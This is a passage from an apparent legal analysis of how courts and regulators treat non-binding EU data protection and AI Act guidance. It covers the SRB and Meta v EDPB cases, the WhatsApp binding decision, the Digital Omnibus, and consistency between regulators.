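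The judges also responded to the EDPB's warning. If a company passes on coded data and a later recipient might reasonably be able to identify people, the data count as personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipient does with them. A developer that published a coded dataset online would therefore find it hard to argue that the GDPR did not apply.

The regulators lost on the general principle but won on the other points. The judges held that a personal opinion is inherently linked to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse the content, purpose and effect of each comment. They also held that the duty to name recipients applies when an organisation collects the data and is judged from that organisation's point of view. The SRB had the key, so it should have told people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The CJEU set aside the General Court's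 judgment and sent the case back for a decision on a separate complaint about good administration.

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, takes the judgment as support for a "relative" approach, in which the same records can be personal data for one company and not for another. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox gave clients a more cautious summary in *“Manifestly excessive” requests under GDPR* (2026), saying that a company's privacy policy should still disclose that it passes pseudonymised data to others. The judgment may also help a company that runs someone else's AI model argue that the model is anonymous in its hands, even if the developer could extract training data, but the CJEU has not ruled on that.

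The judges in the SRB case did not mention the draft guidelines, which the EDPB had published after the hearing. But they rejected the EDPB's view knowingly, because it had put its arguments to them directly. The bench had not become less friendly to regulators since SCHUFA, because three of the five judges sat in both cases. Both times the judges started from the wording, context and purpose of the legislation, which led them to the Working Party's view in SCHUFA and away from the EDPB's in the SRB case.

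In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority published the view that a purely commercial interest can never be a legitimate interest. It then fined the Dutch tennis association €525,000 for selling members' data to sponsors. The CJEU rejected the authority's view in October 2024, holding that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, though the company must still pass the other steps of the test.

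### How often courts cite guidance

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the CJEU or its advocates general cite the EDPB or the Working Party. Krämer, in *EU Data Protection Law in Action*, calls the influence of their guidelines "substantial" and points to citations in the CJEU's judgments and opinions. Krämer's one example, an opinion by Pikamäe in another case involving SCHUFA, shows that citation happens but not how often.

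In *Mapping data protection legal mobilization before the CJEU*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) studied all the court's data protection judgments from 2014 to 2023 to learn who uses the court to change data protection law, on which topics and with what success. Another researcher could count the references to guidance in the same judgments.

A count of references to guidance would need careful interpretation. It might find none in SCHUFA's main holding, although the judges reached the same conclusion as the Working Party. It would find several mentions of the EDPB in the SRB judgment, but these come from the summary of the EDPB's arguments, which the judges rejected. Advocates general have more room for references because their opinions are longer and more discursive than judgments, but those opinions do not bind the judges. A useful count would separate opinions from judgments and record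 whether the judges or advocate general agreed with the guidance, rejected it or only reported that a party had relied on it.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

National judges may have more use for guidance than the CJEU, because they often have to decide quickly and without an EU precedent. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne had to do so in May 2025, after a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked it to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on 23 May, four days before training was due to start.

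The judges accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and did not need consent. They found that training AI was a legitimate purpose, and that Meta could not achieve it equally well by less intrusive means, because training takes large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. In weighing Meta's interests against those of its users, they relied partly on the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. They thought Meta had responded to the opinion with measures that considerably reduced the intrusion, including de-identifying data and letting people object. They also counted it in Meta's favour that search engines could already find the posts and that users could make them private.

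Judges who had only days to decide used the EDPB's approach to mitigating measures as a framework for assessing Meta's plan. They also noted that the Irish authority had not taken action against Meta. The judges also rejected the consumer association's second claim, that Meta was combining data from different services in breach of the Digital Markets Act, but acknowledged that there was no case law on the point. The joint guidelines on that Act did not appear for another five months.

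The ruling is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. The EDPB had left the balancing to be done case by case, so the judges could cite it in support of Meta without giving up any of their own discretion. It is less clear what they would have done if the EDPB had declared such training unlawful without consent. They also made only a preliminary assessment, because the application was for an urgent injunction, and judges in a full trial could reach a different result.

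American courts treat guidance in much the same way. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a dispute over overtime pay, the US Supreme Court held that an agency's interpretation does not control the courts. Its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, and on whatever else gives it "power to persuade". From 1984, under *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), telling judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The change affected formal regulations more than guidance, because the Court had already held in 2000 that informal documents such as opinion letters do not get *Chevron* deference. European judges must consider guidance under *Grimaldi*, and American judges weigh it largely by its reasoning under *Skidmore*, so in practice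 a well-argued guideline should carry about the same weight with both.

### When a court rejects guidance that a company followed

The consequences of mistaken guidance depend on whether it was too strict or too lenient. If it was too strict, a company that followed it has broken no law but may have wasted money. A developer that refused to buy coded records because of the EDPB's draft guidelines might have given up data it could lawfully have used, and nobody would compensate it. A small company may also go bankrupt before a court rules in its favour. VoetbalTV, which streamed amateur football matches in the Netherlands, went bankrupt in 2020 after a dispute with the Dutch data protection authority, which had fined it €575,000 based on a strict view of commercial interests. A court annulled the fine two months after the bankruptcy.

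Guidance that was too lenient is more dangerous, because a company that followed it has broken the law. The CJEU's interpretation of a provision normally applies from the date the provision took effect, not from the date of the judgment. The court limits this only in exceptional cases. A credit agency that calculated scores from 2018 to 2023, believing that only banks took decisions, had therefore been taking automated decisions all along in the relevant circumstances.

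Relying on guidance does not protect a company from an order to change or stop what it is doing, because authorities can issue such orders whether or not anyone was at fault.

Following guidance can help a company avoid or reduce a fine. In a 2023 case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the CJEU held that authorities may fine a company under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company can be fined even if it did not realise it was breaking the rules, as long as it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. If the maker of the CV software had followed a published EDPB guideline exactly, an authority would struggle to show negligence, because the EDPB's job is to explain the law. Even if the authority did find negligence, it would have to consider mitigating circumstances when it set the amount.

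An older competition case, *Schenker* (2013), supports the opposite view. A group of freight companies in Austria had relied on a law firm's advice and on an Austrian court decision that treated their price agreement as a minor cartel. The CJEU held that neither protected them from a fine for breaking EU competition law. The Austrian court had no power to declare that conduct complied with EU law, and the EDPB likewise has no power to clear a particular company. However, the EDPB's legal tasks include issuing guidelines on the GDPR, so relying on it is more reasonable than relying on a private lawyer. The CJEU does not seem to have decided whether following an EDPB guideline rules out negligence. The defence should be stronger if the guideline dealt with the company's exact situation, and weaker if the company knew that the question was already before the court. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU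 took more than two years to answer the German court's question, so a careful company had time to prepare.

Companies can also argue that an authority should honour the expectations it has created. This argument works best when the same body writes the guidance and enforces the law. The CJEU has held, for example, that the Commission can't depart from its published guidelines on competition fines without giving reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. The EDPB writes guidelines but national authorities impose the fines, so a company can't easily claim that the authority limited its own discretion. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models can therefore make this argument, because the Commission supervises them, but the maker of the CV software hardly can, because it will usually answer to a national authority.

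An authority's promise does not bind a court, even when it binds the authority. The Commission warns in its February 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices that only the CJEU can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

Relying on guidance helps least against claims from people whose data a company has misused. Under the GDPR, they can seek compensation for material and other harm, and the company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Arthur Cox reported that the CJEU held in 2025 that the seriousness of the company's fault does not affect the amount. A company that followed official advice in good faith would therefore owe as much as a careless one. Awards can be small, and claimants have to prove actual harm. The General Court ordered the Commission to pay one person €400 for unlawfully transferring their data to the United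 States. But if 2,000 of the 200,000 people whose old applications trained the CV software each won that amount, the company would owe €800,000.

Legislators can write a proper reliance defence into law. Harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, and authorities must consider adherence to an approved code of conduct when they set a GDPR fine. The AI Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision, are an even clearer example. Under Article 57(12), a company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines under the Act. If the maker of the CV software got a place in a sandbox, it would have a protection that no published guideline offers, although it would still be liable for any harm its testing caused to applicants.

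## Who can challenge guidance that binds no one?

If the maker of the CV software thinks a guideline misreads the law, it may want a court to strike the guideline down before an authority fines the company for doing something else. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the General Court to annul an act of an EU body, usually within two months, if the act has binding legal effects and directly changes the company's legal position. Guidance has no such effects, so the court cannot annul it. But when regulators in 30 countries agree on a reading of the law, a company may still have to redesign its main source of income.

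### Opinion 08/2024 on "consent or pay"

Meta brought the leading case on this problem. Facebook and Instagram earn most of their revenue from behavioural advertising, which Meta targets by tracking what people do online. In a German competition case in July 2023, the CJEU held that users who refuse such tracking must get, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative". That November Meta gave its European users a choice between accepting the tracking and paying for a version without ads, at first €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 in the mobile apps.

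The data protection authorities of Norway, the Netherlands and Hamburg asked the EDPB when consent from people who face such a choice is valid. Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The EDPB answered in Opinion 08/2024 of 17 April 2024, which covered only "large online platforms". Authorities were to identify these platforms by factors such as the number of users, the company's market position and the volume of data.

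The EDPB concluded that in most cases a large platform will not obtain valid consent if it offers only those two options. The platform should consider offering an equivalent version without a fee. If it charges for that version, it should also consider a third, free version without behavioural advertising, such as one with ads matched to the page being read or to topics users pick. Authorities should check whether the fee is so high that people have no real choice, and whether those who neither consent nor pay would lose a service they need for work or social life.

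Meta expected a free third option to reduce its revenue because many users would choose it, advertisers would pay less for ads without tracking, and fewer people would buy subscriptions.

### Meta v EDPB

In June 2024 Meta asked the General Court to annul the opinion and award it compensation. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 27 June 2024* (2024) summarises Meta's seven pleas. Meta argued that the EDPB had misread the 2023 judgment, created an obligation that the GDPR doesn't contain, and disproportionately restricted its freedom to conduct a business. It also alleged that the EDPB had treated it unequally, shown bias, and failed to hear it.

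The most ambitious plea relied on two judgments to challenge the EDPB's power to issue such opinions at all. In *Meroni* (1958), the CJEU held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body, but not discretion wide enough to set policy. In *Romano* (1981), it held that the Council could not let a committee of national officials adopt acts with the force of law. The CJEU relaxed these limits in 2014, when it accepted that the EU's securities regulator could ban short selling in emergencies because legislators had defined the power closely and courts could review its use.

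Meta argued that Article 64(2) of the GDPR was unlawful under these judgments, or that the EDPB had to read it narrowly. The Council's lawyers planned to intervene to defend the article against this argument, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the General Court of the European Union* (2024). But the argument could succeed only if the opinion was more than advice, since a committee that only advises does not make law. The EDPB could therefore answer it as it answered the whole action, by saying that the opinion bound nobody.

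The General Court agreed and dismissed the case on 29 April 2025 without a hearing, so it never ruled on *Meroni* and *Romano*. As under *Grimaldi*, the judges looked at the document's content, its context and the EDPB's powers to decide whether it was binding, rather than relying on its title. In their order, *Ordonnance du Tribunal (dixième chambre)* (2025), they found that the EDPB had given authorities a framework for analysis and repeatedly told them to assess each case separately. Meta pointed to phrases such as "should" and "in most cases", but the judges read them as a call for platforms to think hard about alternatives, not as a general condemnation of "consent or pay".

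The EDPB won the case, but the judges rejected its view that authorities must take "utmost account" of general opinions like this one.

Meta also argued that an authority that departs from an opinion risks a binding decision against it. The judges replied that only the later decision would be binding, and that the EDPB might revise its general view once it examined a real case. The Irish authority had told Meta that it felt obliged to take the opinion into account. That made no difference, because the authorities' duty to cooperate cannot make a non-binding text binding.

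Meta also argued that courts in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein might enforce the opinion and leave the CJEU no chance to correct it. These countries apply the GDPR without being EU members, and their courts cannot refer questions to the CJEU. The judges pointed out that those courts can consult the court of the European Free Trade Association, and that differences between the two systems are a known drawback of applying EU rules outside the EU.

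The claim for compensation failed for reasons that would defeat most similar claims, whether the company waits for enforcement or complies early. A claimant must prove unlawful conduct, real and certain damage, and a direct link between them. The judges found Meta's damage uncertain because it depended on what the Irish authority or the EDPB might do later. If Meta instead changed its service on its own initiative, the loss would result from its own choice.

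Meta had already cut its subscription prices and added a free version with less personalised ads in November 2024, before the ruling. Meta faced pressure from both the opinion and a Commission investigation of the same model under the Digital Markets Act. In April 2025 the Commission found the model illegal (Newman, 2025, *Meta appeals to EU top court*) and fined the company €200 million. Meta could challenge that decision directly because it was binding.

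Meta appealed to the CJEU on 10 July 2025 (LexisNexis, *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order*, 2025). It accused the General Court of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning" (MLex, *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court*, 2025). The appeal, C-454/25 P, was still pending on 11 June 2026 (Barczentewicz, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026).

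### Binding decisions can go to court

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had more success against a binding decision. In December 2020 the Irish authority sent its counterparts a draft decision on how WhatsApp informed people about the use of their data. Some objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute in Binding Decision 1/2021. The board found further infringements and told the Irish authority to reconsider the fine, which rose from a proposed €30–50 million to €225 million. The General Court rejected WhatsApp's action in 2022. It considered the EDPB's decision an intermediate step and told WhatsApp to challenge the final Irish decision in a national court.

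The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling in February 2026. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), it held that the EDPB's decision bound the national authorities, settled the EDPB's position for good and left the Irish authority no discretion over the result. The decision therefore directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The General Court now has to decide whether WhatsApp broke the law.

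The judgment matters beyond this case. The EDPB (2026) listed seven other pending actions by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok against its binding decisions. Companies also have to act faster now, because under CJEU case law, anyone who clearly could have sued directly but missed the deadline can't challenge the same act later through a national court.

Authorities can challenge binding decisions too, but the Irish authority lost when it tried. In December 2022 the EDPB ordered it to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used personal data, after complaints from 2018. The authority publicly called the orders "open-ended and speculative" and sued, arguing that the EDPB had exceeded its powers. The General Court dismissed all three cases on 29 January 2025. It confirmed that the EDPB may tell a national authority to widen its analysis, investigate further and adopt new decisions,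 according to LexisNexis' *EU General Court upholds EDPB power to require broader GDPR investigations* (2025). IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC* added that such orders do not infringe the authority's independence.

The WhatsApp judgment probably doesn't help Meta's appeal over "consent or pay". WhatsApp succeeded because the EDPB had taken a final position on its case that no authority could depart from. Opinion 08/2024 leaves the assessment to authorities and does not analyse Meta's service in full. To win, Meta would have to persuade the CJEU to consider an act's practical effects as well as its legal effects. The CJEU declined to do that in 2018, against the advice of its advocate general, when Belgium challenged a Commission recommendation on online gambling.

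If courts can review binding decisions but not opinions, the EDPB has a reason to prefer opinions. Meta accused it of choosing a non-binding form to avoid review. The evidence for that is weak in this case, because three national authorities requested the opinion and the GDPR obliged the EDPB to answer. But those authorities are also its members, and any of them can request an opinion. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, which it credited to better cooperation among authorities.

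### Asking through a national court

A company can still get the CJEU to examine guidance if it first finds something to challenge in a national court. Article 267 of the treaty lets national judges ask the CJEU whether an EU act is valid, even if the act is not binding. The leading case is *FBF* (2021), named after the French banking federation. In 2016 the European Banking Authority issued guidelines on how banks should design and oversee products such as loans and accounts, and in 2017 the French banking supervisor announced that it would apply them. The federation challenged the announcement before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, arguing that legislators had never given the European authority power over this subject. The French judges referred the question to the CJEU.

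The CJEU confirmed that the federation could not have sued directly, because the guidelines were not binding. But it checked whether the European Banking Authority had stayed within its powers, and said this check must be strict because legislators had defined those powers precisely. It also held that EU law doesn't require someone who challenges the guidelines in a national court to show that the guidelines concern them directly and individually. The court upheld the guidelines after comparing them with the laws the authority oversees.

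The General Court mentioned this route when it dismissed Meta's case. Meta would first need a decision against it that applied the opinion, presumably from the Irish authority. It could then challenge that decision in an Irish court and ask the judges to refer the matter to the EU Court of Justice.

For a company in Meta's position, the route is slow, since the judgment in *FBF* came more than five years after the guidelines. The *FBF* argument about powers would also be weaker against the EDPB, because the GDPR lets the EDPB issue guidance on any question about the regulation's application. Meta would do better to ask the CJEU what valid consent requires. An answer that contradicted the opinion would make the opinion useless even without a ruling on its validity, much as *EDPS v SRB* undercut the EDPB's draft guidelines on coded data.

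### Does unreviewed guidance work as law?

Critics think these routes leave too much power unchecked. After the General Court's order, Barczentewicz's *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* called the EDPB's guidance "quasi-legislation without accountability". It argues that the EDPB writes detailed documents in mandatory language, national authorities treat them as rules, and companies comply before any judge has reviewed the EDPB's interpretation. Indirect review, if it ever comes, is likely to be "too little, too late".

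The claim that guidance works as law in practice is partly right. The Irish authority told Meta that it felt obliged to consider an opinion that, according to the General Court, was not binding on anyone. But Meta was under close supervision and faced a second investigation into the same model. Companies that expect no inspection have often treated the GDPR itself as paperwork, so guidance hardly works as law for them.

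Judicial review is compatible with the independence that defenders of the EDPB cite and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires of data protection supervisors. Independence is a good reason to stop governments and the Commission from dictating how authorities read the law. In a 2010 case about Germany's authorities, the CJEU treated independence as freedom from outside instructions and noted that supervisors remain subject to the courts.

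Consultation gives companies more say over the EDPB's guidelines than over its opinions, even though opinions can lead to a binding decision against an authority. The EDPB publishes most guidelines in draft and invites comments, which it also publishes. In 2025 it launched five consultations on guidelines and recommendations. It normally publishes no draft of an opinion under Article 64(2), because it has at most fourteen weeks to adopt one. It held an event for interested groups before it adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, but the GDPR does not require such events.

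Another defence is that any company can challenge the decision that eventually affects it. That protects Meta, which can pay for years of litigation, better than it protects a firm with twenty employees. A company that follows the guidance never receives a decision, so it has nothing to challenge, and a company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. But companies face much the same choice over the legislation itself, since they can rarely ask the General Court to annul a law. Without the opinion, Meta would still have had to guess what "freely given" consent meant, and the authorities of 30 countries would have been free to disagree.

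French courts already offer a stronger remedy. Since 2016 the Conseil d'État has reviewed non-binding documents from regulators that have significant effects, especially economic ones, or aim to influence behaviour significantly. In 2019 the French data protection authority published guidelines that ruled out cookie walls, which block a website to anyone who refuses tracking. Advertising and media associations sued, without any company having to break the rule first. Within a year, in June 2020, the Conseil d'État struck out the passage because the authority could not create a general ban through guidance.

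Meta might well have lost even under the French test, because the French ban was struck down for being absolute, while the EDPB wrote "in most cases" and listed factors. This cautious wording also helped the EDPB keep the case out of court. Guidance bodies that want to avoid review therefore have a reason to hedge, although companies learn less from hedged guidance. If the CJEU adopted the French approach, the EDPB would have to defend its reasons whatever wording it chose, but it might respond by writing less.

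Barczentewicz also proposes remedies that don't depend on judges, such as mandatory proportionality assessments and an independent review of EDPB documents by experts from several disciplines. Such a review would suit Article 64(2) opinions best, since the EDPB adopts them without consultation, but it would need a longer deadline than fourteen weeks.

### The Digital Omnibus and who interprets the GDPR

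In November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle some of these questions by amending the GDPR instead, through its Digital Omnibus on data (a separate proposal from the AI amendment of July 2026). A new Article 41a would have let the Commission adopt implementing acts, which are binding rules on how to apply a law, specifying when coded data "no longer constitutes personal data for certain entities", as quoted from the draft in Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. This would have moved much of the question away from the EDPB, whose draft guidelines already covered it.

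IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that the EDPB and the EDPS objected to letting the Commission decide by implementing act what stops being personal data, because that affects the scope of data protection law. Most member states sided with them. In the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, the Presidency deleted Article 41a and proposed that the EDPB issue an Article 64(2) opinion instead. It wrote that interpretation "remains within the sole remit of independent supervisory authorities". Citing the General Court's order against Meta, it explained that the opinion would not bind anyone but could lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

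The Council's text of 21 May, as Barczentewicz describes it, gives the EDPB twelve months from the law's entry into force to adopt the opinion. It treats several other disputed questions in a similar way:

| Question | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When are coded data personal? | Narrower definition, plus implementing acts by the Commission | No change to the definition; an explanation in the preamble and an EDPB opinion |
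| Can developers train AI on the basis of legitimate interest? | A new article confirming it, with an unconditional right to object | No article; a mention in the preamble and the usual balancing test |
| What about sensitive data that ends up in training data by accident? | A new exemption | An exemption limited to "incidental and residual" data, with extra conditions |
| When may software decide alone? | A rewritten Article 22 | Article 22 stays a right not to face such decisions, and the EDPB specifies criteria for profiling |

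The Presidency said it dropped the article on AI training because a new provision would add no legal certainty. Data protection authorities had already confirmed, in Opinion 28/2024 and other documents, that developers can rely on legitimate interest. Legislators were thus treating non-binding guidance as a reason not to write a binding rule, although the CJEU could still reject the guidance.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the Commission's power in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Barczentewicz called the replacement "worse than useless" because the EDPB would help to define the limits of its own jurisdiction. That objection has some force, because the EDPB had recently argued for a wider definition before the CJEU and lost, but the EDPB cannot overrule that judgment.

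The two designs also differ in who can go to court. An implementing act would have been binding, so a company might have been able to challenge it directly. The Commission would also have needed approval from a committee of member states. An EDPB opinion comes from a more independent body, but courts cannot review it directly. Legislators could combine independence with early review by letting companies challenge opinions in court, but neither version does this.

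None of this was law by June 2026. The Council and the European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees had not yet agreed on their positions.

### Challenging the Commission's AI Act guidelines

Companies that challenge the Commission's AI Act guidelines will probably face the same obstacle as Meta. The General Court's test depends on a measure's content, its context and the issuing body's powers, and Article 96 lets the Commission issue guidelines but not add duties. *Meroni* and *Romano* would help little, because they limit what legislators can delegate to outside bodies, and the Commission is an EU institution with its own powers. A challenger would have to argue that a guideline goes beyond the Act or contradicts it.

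That argument has worked for governments. In 1997 France persuaded the CJEU to annul a Commission communication on pension funds because the text was presented as an interpretation but imposed new obligations. Member states don't have to show that an act concerns them directly. The AI Board can't block a guideline, but a government that loses an argument there could therefore sue within two months if it believed the guideline created new duties. The case would fail if the guideline only took a debatable view of existing duties.

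Providers of general-purpose AI models have a shorter route to challenging guidance than most companies, because the Commission both writes their guidelines and enforces their duties. If the Commission fines a provider, the provider can challenge both the fine and the guideline in the same case before the General Court. Companies fined for breaking competition law have challenged the Commission's guidelines on fines this way. Companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises under the 2026 amendment can use the same route.

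The maker of the CV software would normally have to go through a national court, as the French banks did. The company might believe that its ranking tool only does preparatory work and falls under an exception, while the Commission's guidelines treat such tools as high-risk. It could wait for its national authority to act, challenge the decision, and ask the judges to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. The duties for recruitment systems start in December 2027, so an answer from that court before 2030 is unlikely.

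The AI Act may offer a counterpart to the WhatsApp route. When one country restricts an AI system and another objects, Article 81 lets the Commission decide whether the restriction is justified, and member states must follow its decision. A provider whose product is taken off the market as a result would have a good argument that it can challenge the decision directly in court. The AI Board cannot issue binding decisions, so its opinions, unlike the EDPB's, cannot lead to a Board ruling that a company could challenge.

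## Does guidance make regulators apply the law in the same way?

A ruling by the CJEU settles what a provision means in every EU country. Most questions never reach the court, so a company that sells its software in five countries may face five interpretations of the same sentence. One of the EDPB's main tasks is to prevent such differences.

### How one law becomes several

The GDPR has the same text across the EU, but national authorities enforce it, each with its own budget, priorities and procedural law. The earlier 1995 directive left them to act largely on their own. *Deficient by Design?* (Gentile and Lynskey, 2022) explains that several authorities could claim the same case and judge it by their own standards. Companies had a reason to settle where the regulator was lenient, and people's protection depended on where they lived.

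Under the GDPR, the lead authority in a cross-border case is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If one of them raises a "relevant and reasoned" objection and the lead authority rejects it, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. Guidelines are supposed to make such disputes rare, because authorities that have already agreed on what a term means should have less to argue about.

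Disputes between authorities are rare. According to EDPB figures that Europrivacy reposted, authorities registered 414 cross-border cases in 2025 and started 1,299 cooperation procedures, 572 of which led to final decisions. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions that year. But an authority that disagrees may stay silent because it expects to lose or doesn't want a long procedure. The figures also cover only cross-border cases, so they don't show whether two authorities would treat a local hospital in the same way.

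Guidance is less able to remove differences in procedure. People can ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, but Gentile and Lynskey report that authorities require different proof that the organisation represents them. A complaint that satisfies the authority where the person lives may therefore stall with the lead authority. The EDPB's guidelines on cooperation explain what "without delay" means and the minimum a draft decision must contain, but they cannot change national procedural law. Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues point out in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it?* that legislators have since added binding procedural rules on GDPR enforcement through Regulation 2025/2518. These rules apply from April 2027.

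Authorities can also agree that a company broke the law but disagree about the penalty. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how fines relate to authorities' other powers, such as ordering a company to change its practices.

### Where national guidance and EDPB guidance part ways

Mustert and Santos (2025), in *The European Data Protection Board*, compared the EDPB's guidelines with those of national authorities. They found mismatches among the national guidelines and between those and the EDPB's. One reason they give is that the EDPB issues guidance inconsistently, while national authorities publish their own. Another is that the EDPB's guidelines are not binding, so an authority can keep its own reading after the EDPB has published a different one.

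They also examine whether the EDPB is independent enough when it drafts guidance, and whether politicians, courts, administrative bodies or the public can hold it to account. They conclude that it should keep complete independence, so that it can make full use of its technical expertise, but should answer for its guidance afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, Mustert and Santos (2024) warned that ongoing control or sanctions would threaten that independence. Holding the EDPB to account afterwards might well improve its guidance, but it would not make a national authority follow it.

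Regulators can differ for a long time over what the same law requires, as they did with cookie banners. Under the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law, websites need consent before they place tracking cookies, and the GDPR defines what counts as consent. Many banners had a large "accept" button but hid the option to refuse behind a "settings" link. In January 2022 the French authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept with one click but needed several to refuse. At the time, the Spanish authority, the AEPD, still let websites offer only an accept button and a settings button.

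noyb had filed several hundred complaints about such banners, and in September 2021 the EDPB set up a taskforce to deal with them. When the taskforce reported in January 2023, the vast majority of authorities considered it a breach to leave a reject button off any screen that had an accept button. A few disagreed, because the ePrivacy Directive doesn't mention a reject button. The taskforce recorded both views. A company that wanted to know the rule in a particular country had to look up that country's guidance, and noyb (2024) published a report that compared the taskforce's positions with national ones, practice by practice.

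Spain then changed its position, and in July 2023 the AEPD gave websites until January 2024 to make refusing as prominent as accepting. JD Supra's *Spanish Data Privacy Regulator Issues* describes an earlier revision in which the AEPD also followed the EDPB, accepting its view that visitors do not consent merely by continuing to browse. That revision also ruled out cookie walls that offer no alternative to consent. Shortly before Spain adopted this rule, the Conseil d'État had struck down a similar French ban on cookie walls.

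Cookies are a hard test for guidance because the lead authority system doesn't cover the ePrivacy Directive and the EDPB cannot issue a binding decision about it. Guidance and peer pressure did bring Spain into line on the reject button, but this happened more than three years after the CNIL told French websites to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them.

### Several regulators for one AI system

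Under the AI Act, authorities with different specialisms also have to agree. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and can restrict them. The authority is normally the financial supervisor for AI that banks use in their financial services, and usually the data protection authority for several uses in policing and migration. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents about high-risk systems. Data protection authorities keep all their GDPR powers.

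The maker of the CV software could therefore answer to a market surveillance authority about the software's remaining risk and to a data protection authority about its training data, and an equality body could ask for its bias tests. If the maker adapted the software to score loan applicants, the financial supervisor would probably take over from the market surveillance authority.

These authorities may make conflicting demands. The market surveillance authority could criticise the company for not testing whether its software disadvantages ethnic minorities. If the company then collects data on applicants' ethnicity, the data protection authority could find that synthetic data would have worked just as well. Both could claim to be applying Article 4a's strict necessity test correctly.

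Public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it, and often they must also carry out a data protection impact assessment of the same system. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), a submission from an Irish research centre, recommends that Ireland's AI Act authorities work with the Data Protection Commission to align the two assessments, so that nobody does the same work twice. It also recommends that the authorities coordinate with the AI Office and the AI Board, especially in high-risk sectors.

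The AI Act has no lead authority across countries for most high-risk systems. An authority that restricts a system throughout its national market informs the Commission and the other countries' authorities. If nobody objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must take suitable measures too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides. This procedure can align authorities once one of them has acted, but it does little about an authority that never investigates, because there is no restriction to object to.

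### Joint guidelines by the Commission and the EDPB

The bodies responsible for different laws can help prevent conflicts between them by writing guidance together. The Commission and the EDPB first did so for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the Commission enforces. The DMA stops the largest platforms from combining people's data across services without consent, and national authorities may examine the same practice under the GDPR. In the German Facebook case of 2023, the CJEU held that a competition authority must cooperate with data protection authorities and cannot depart from their decisions on the same conduct.

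The two bodies endorsed their draft in October 2025, as IDPC's *DMA and GDPR* (2025) announced. According to AZOP's *DMA and GDPR*, a notice on the Croatian authority's website, they plan to prepare the final text together after consultation and both adopt it. Joint adoption would make it hard for either to disown the text.

The EDPB wrote its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) without the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The guidelines state, for example, that a platform's recommendations may in some cases count as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EDPB also tells platforms not to store users' ages permanently on the basis of the DSA's child protection rules alone. The Commission has not committed to either reading. The EDPB (2026) received 33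 responses to its draft, and the four public authorities that responded were concerned with avoiding conflicting enforcement.

Guidance that regulators write jointly can still give more than one answer. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank financed by a law firm and more than 85 member companies, criticized the DMA draft for this. According to CIPL (2025), the draft discusses data use between services offered together once under the DMA and once under the GDPR, without reconciling the two. It also doesn't define "data combination" or "cross-use", although the platforms' duties depend on these terms. The centre's members have an interest in looser consent rules, but any company would struggle to follow a document that gives two readings.

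The DMA draft does address "consent or pay", saying that where a platform is free for users who accept tracking, the version for those who refuse should in principle be free too. The centre objected that the question was still before the EU courts. If the final text keeps the passage, Meta will face the same view from the EDPB and the Commission, which enforces the DMA.

Joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law have taken longer than planned:

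- In November 2025 Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*, reported that the head of the EDPS expected them in early 2026.
- In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS wrote that the guidelines would come "later this year".
- In March a Commission official promised a draft in the coming months, without waiting for legislators to finish amending the AI Act, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*.
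- In the week when the European Parliament approved the amendment, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) still described the draft as something that "could come soon", with a final version possible by the end of the year.

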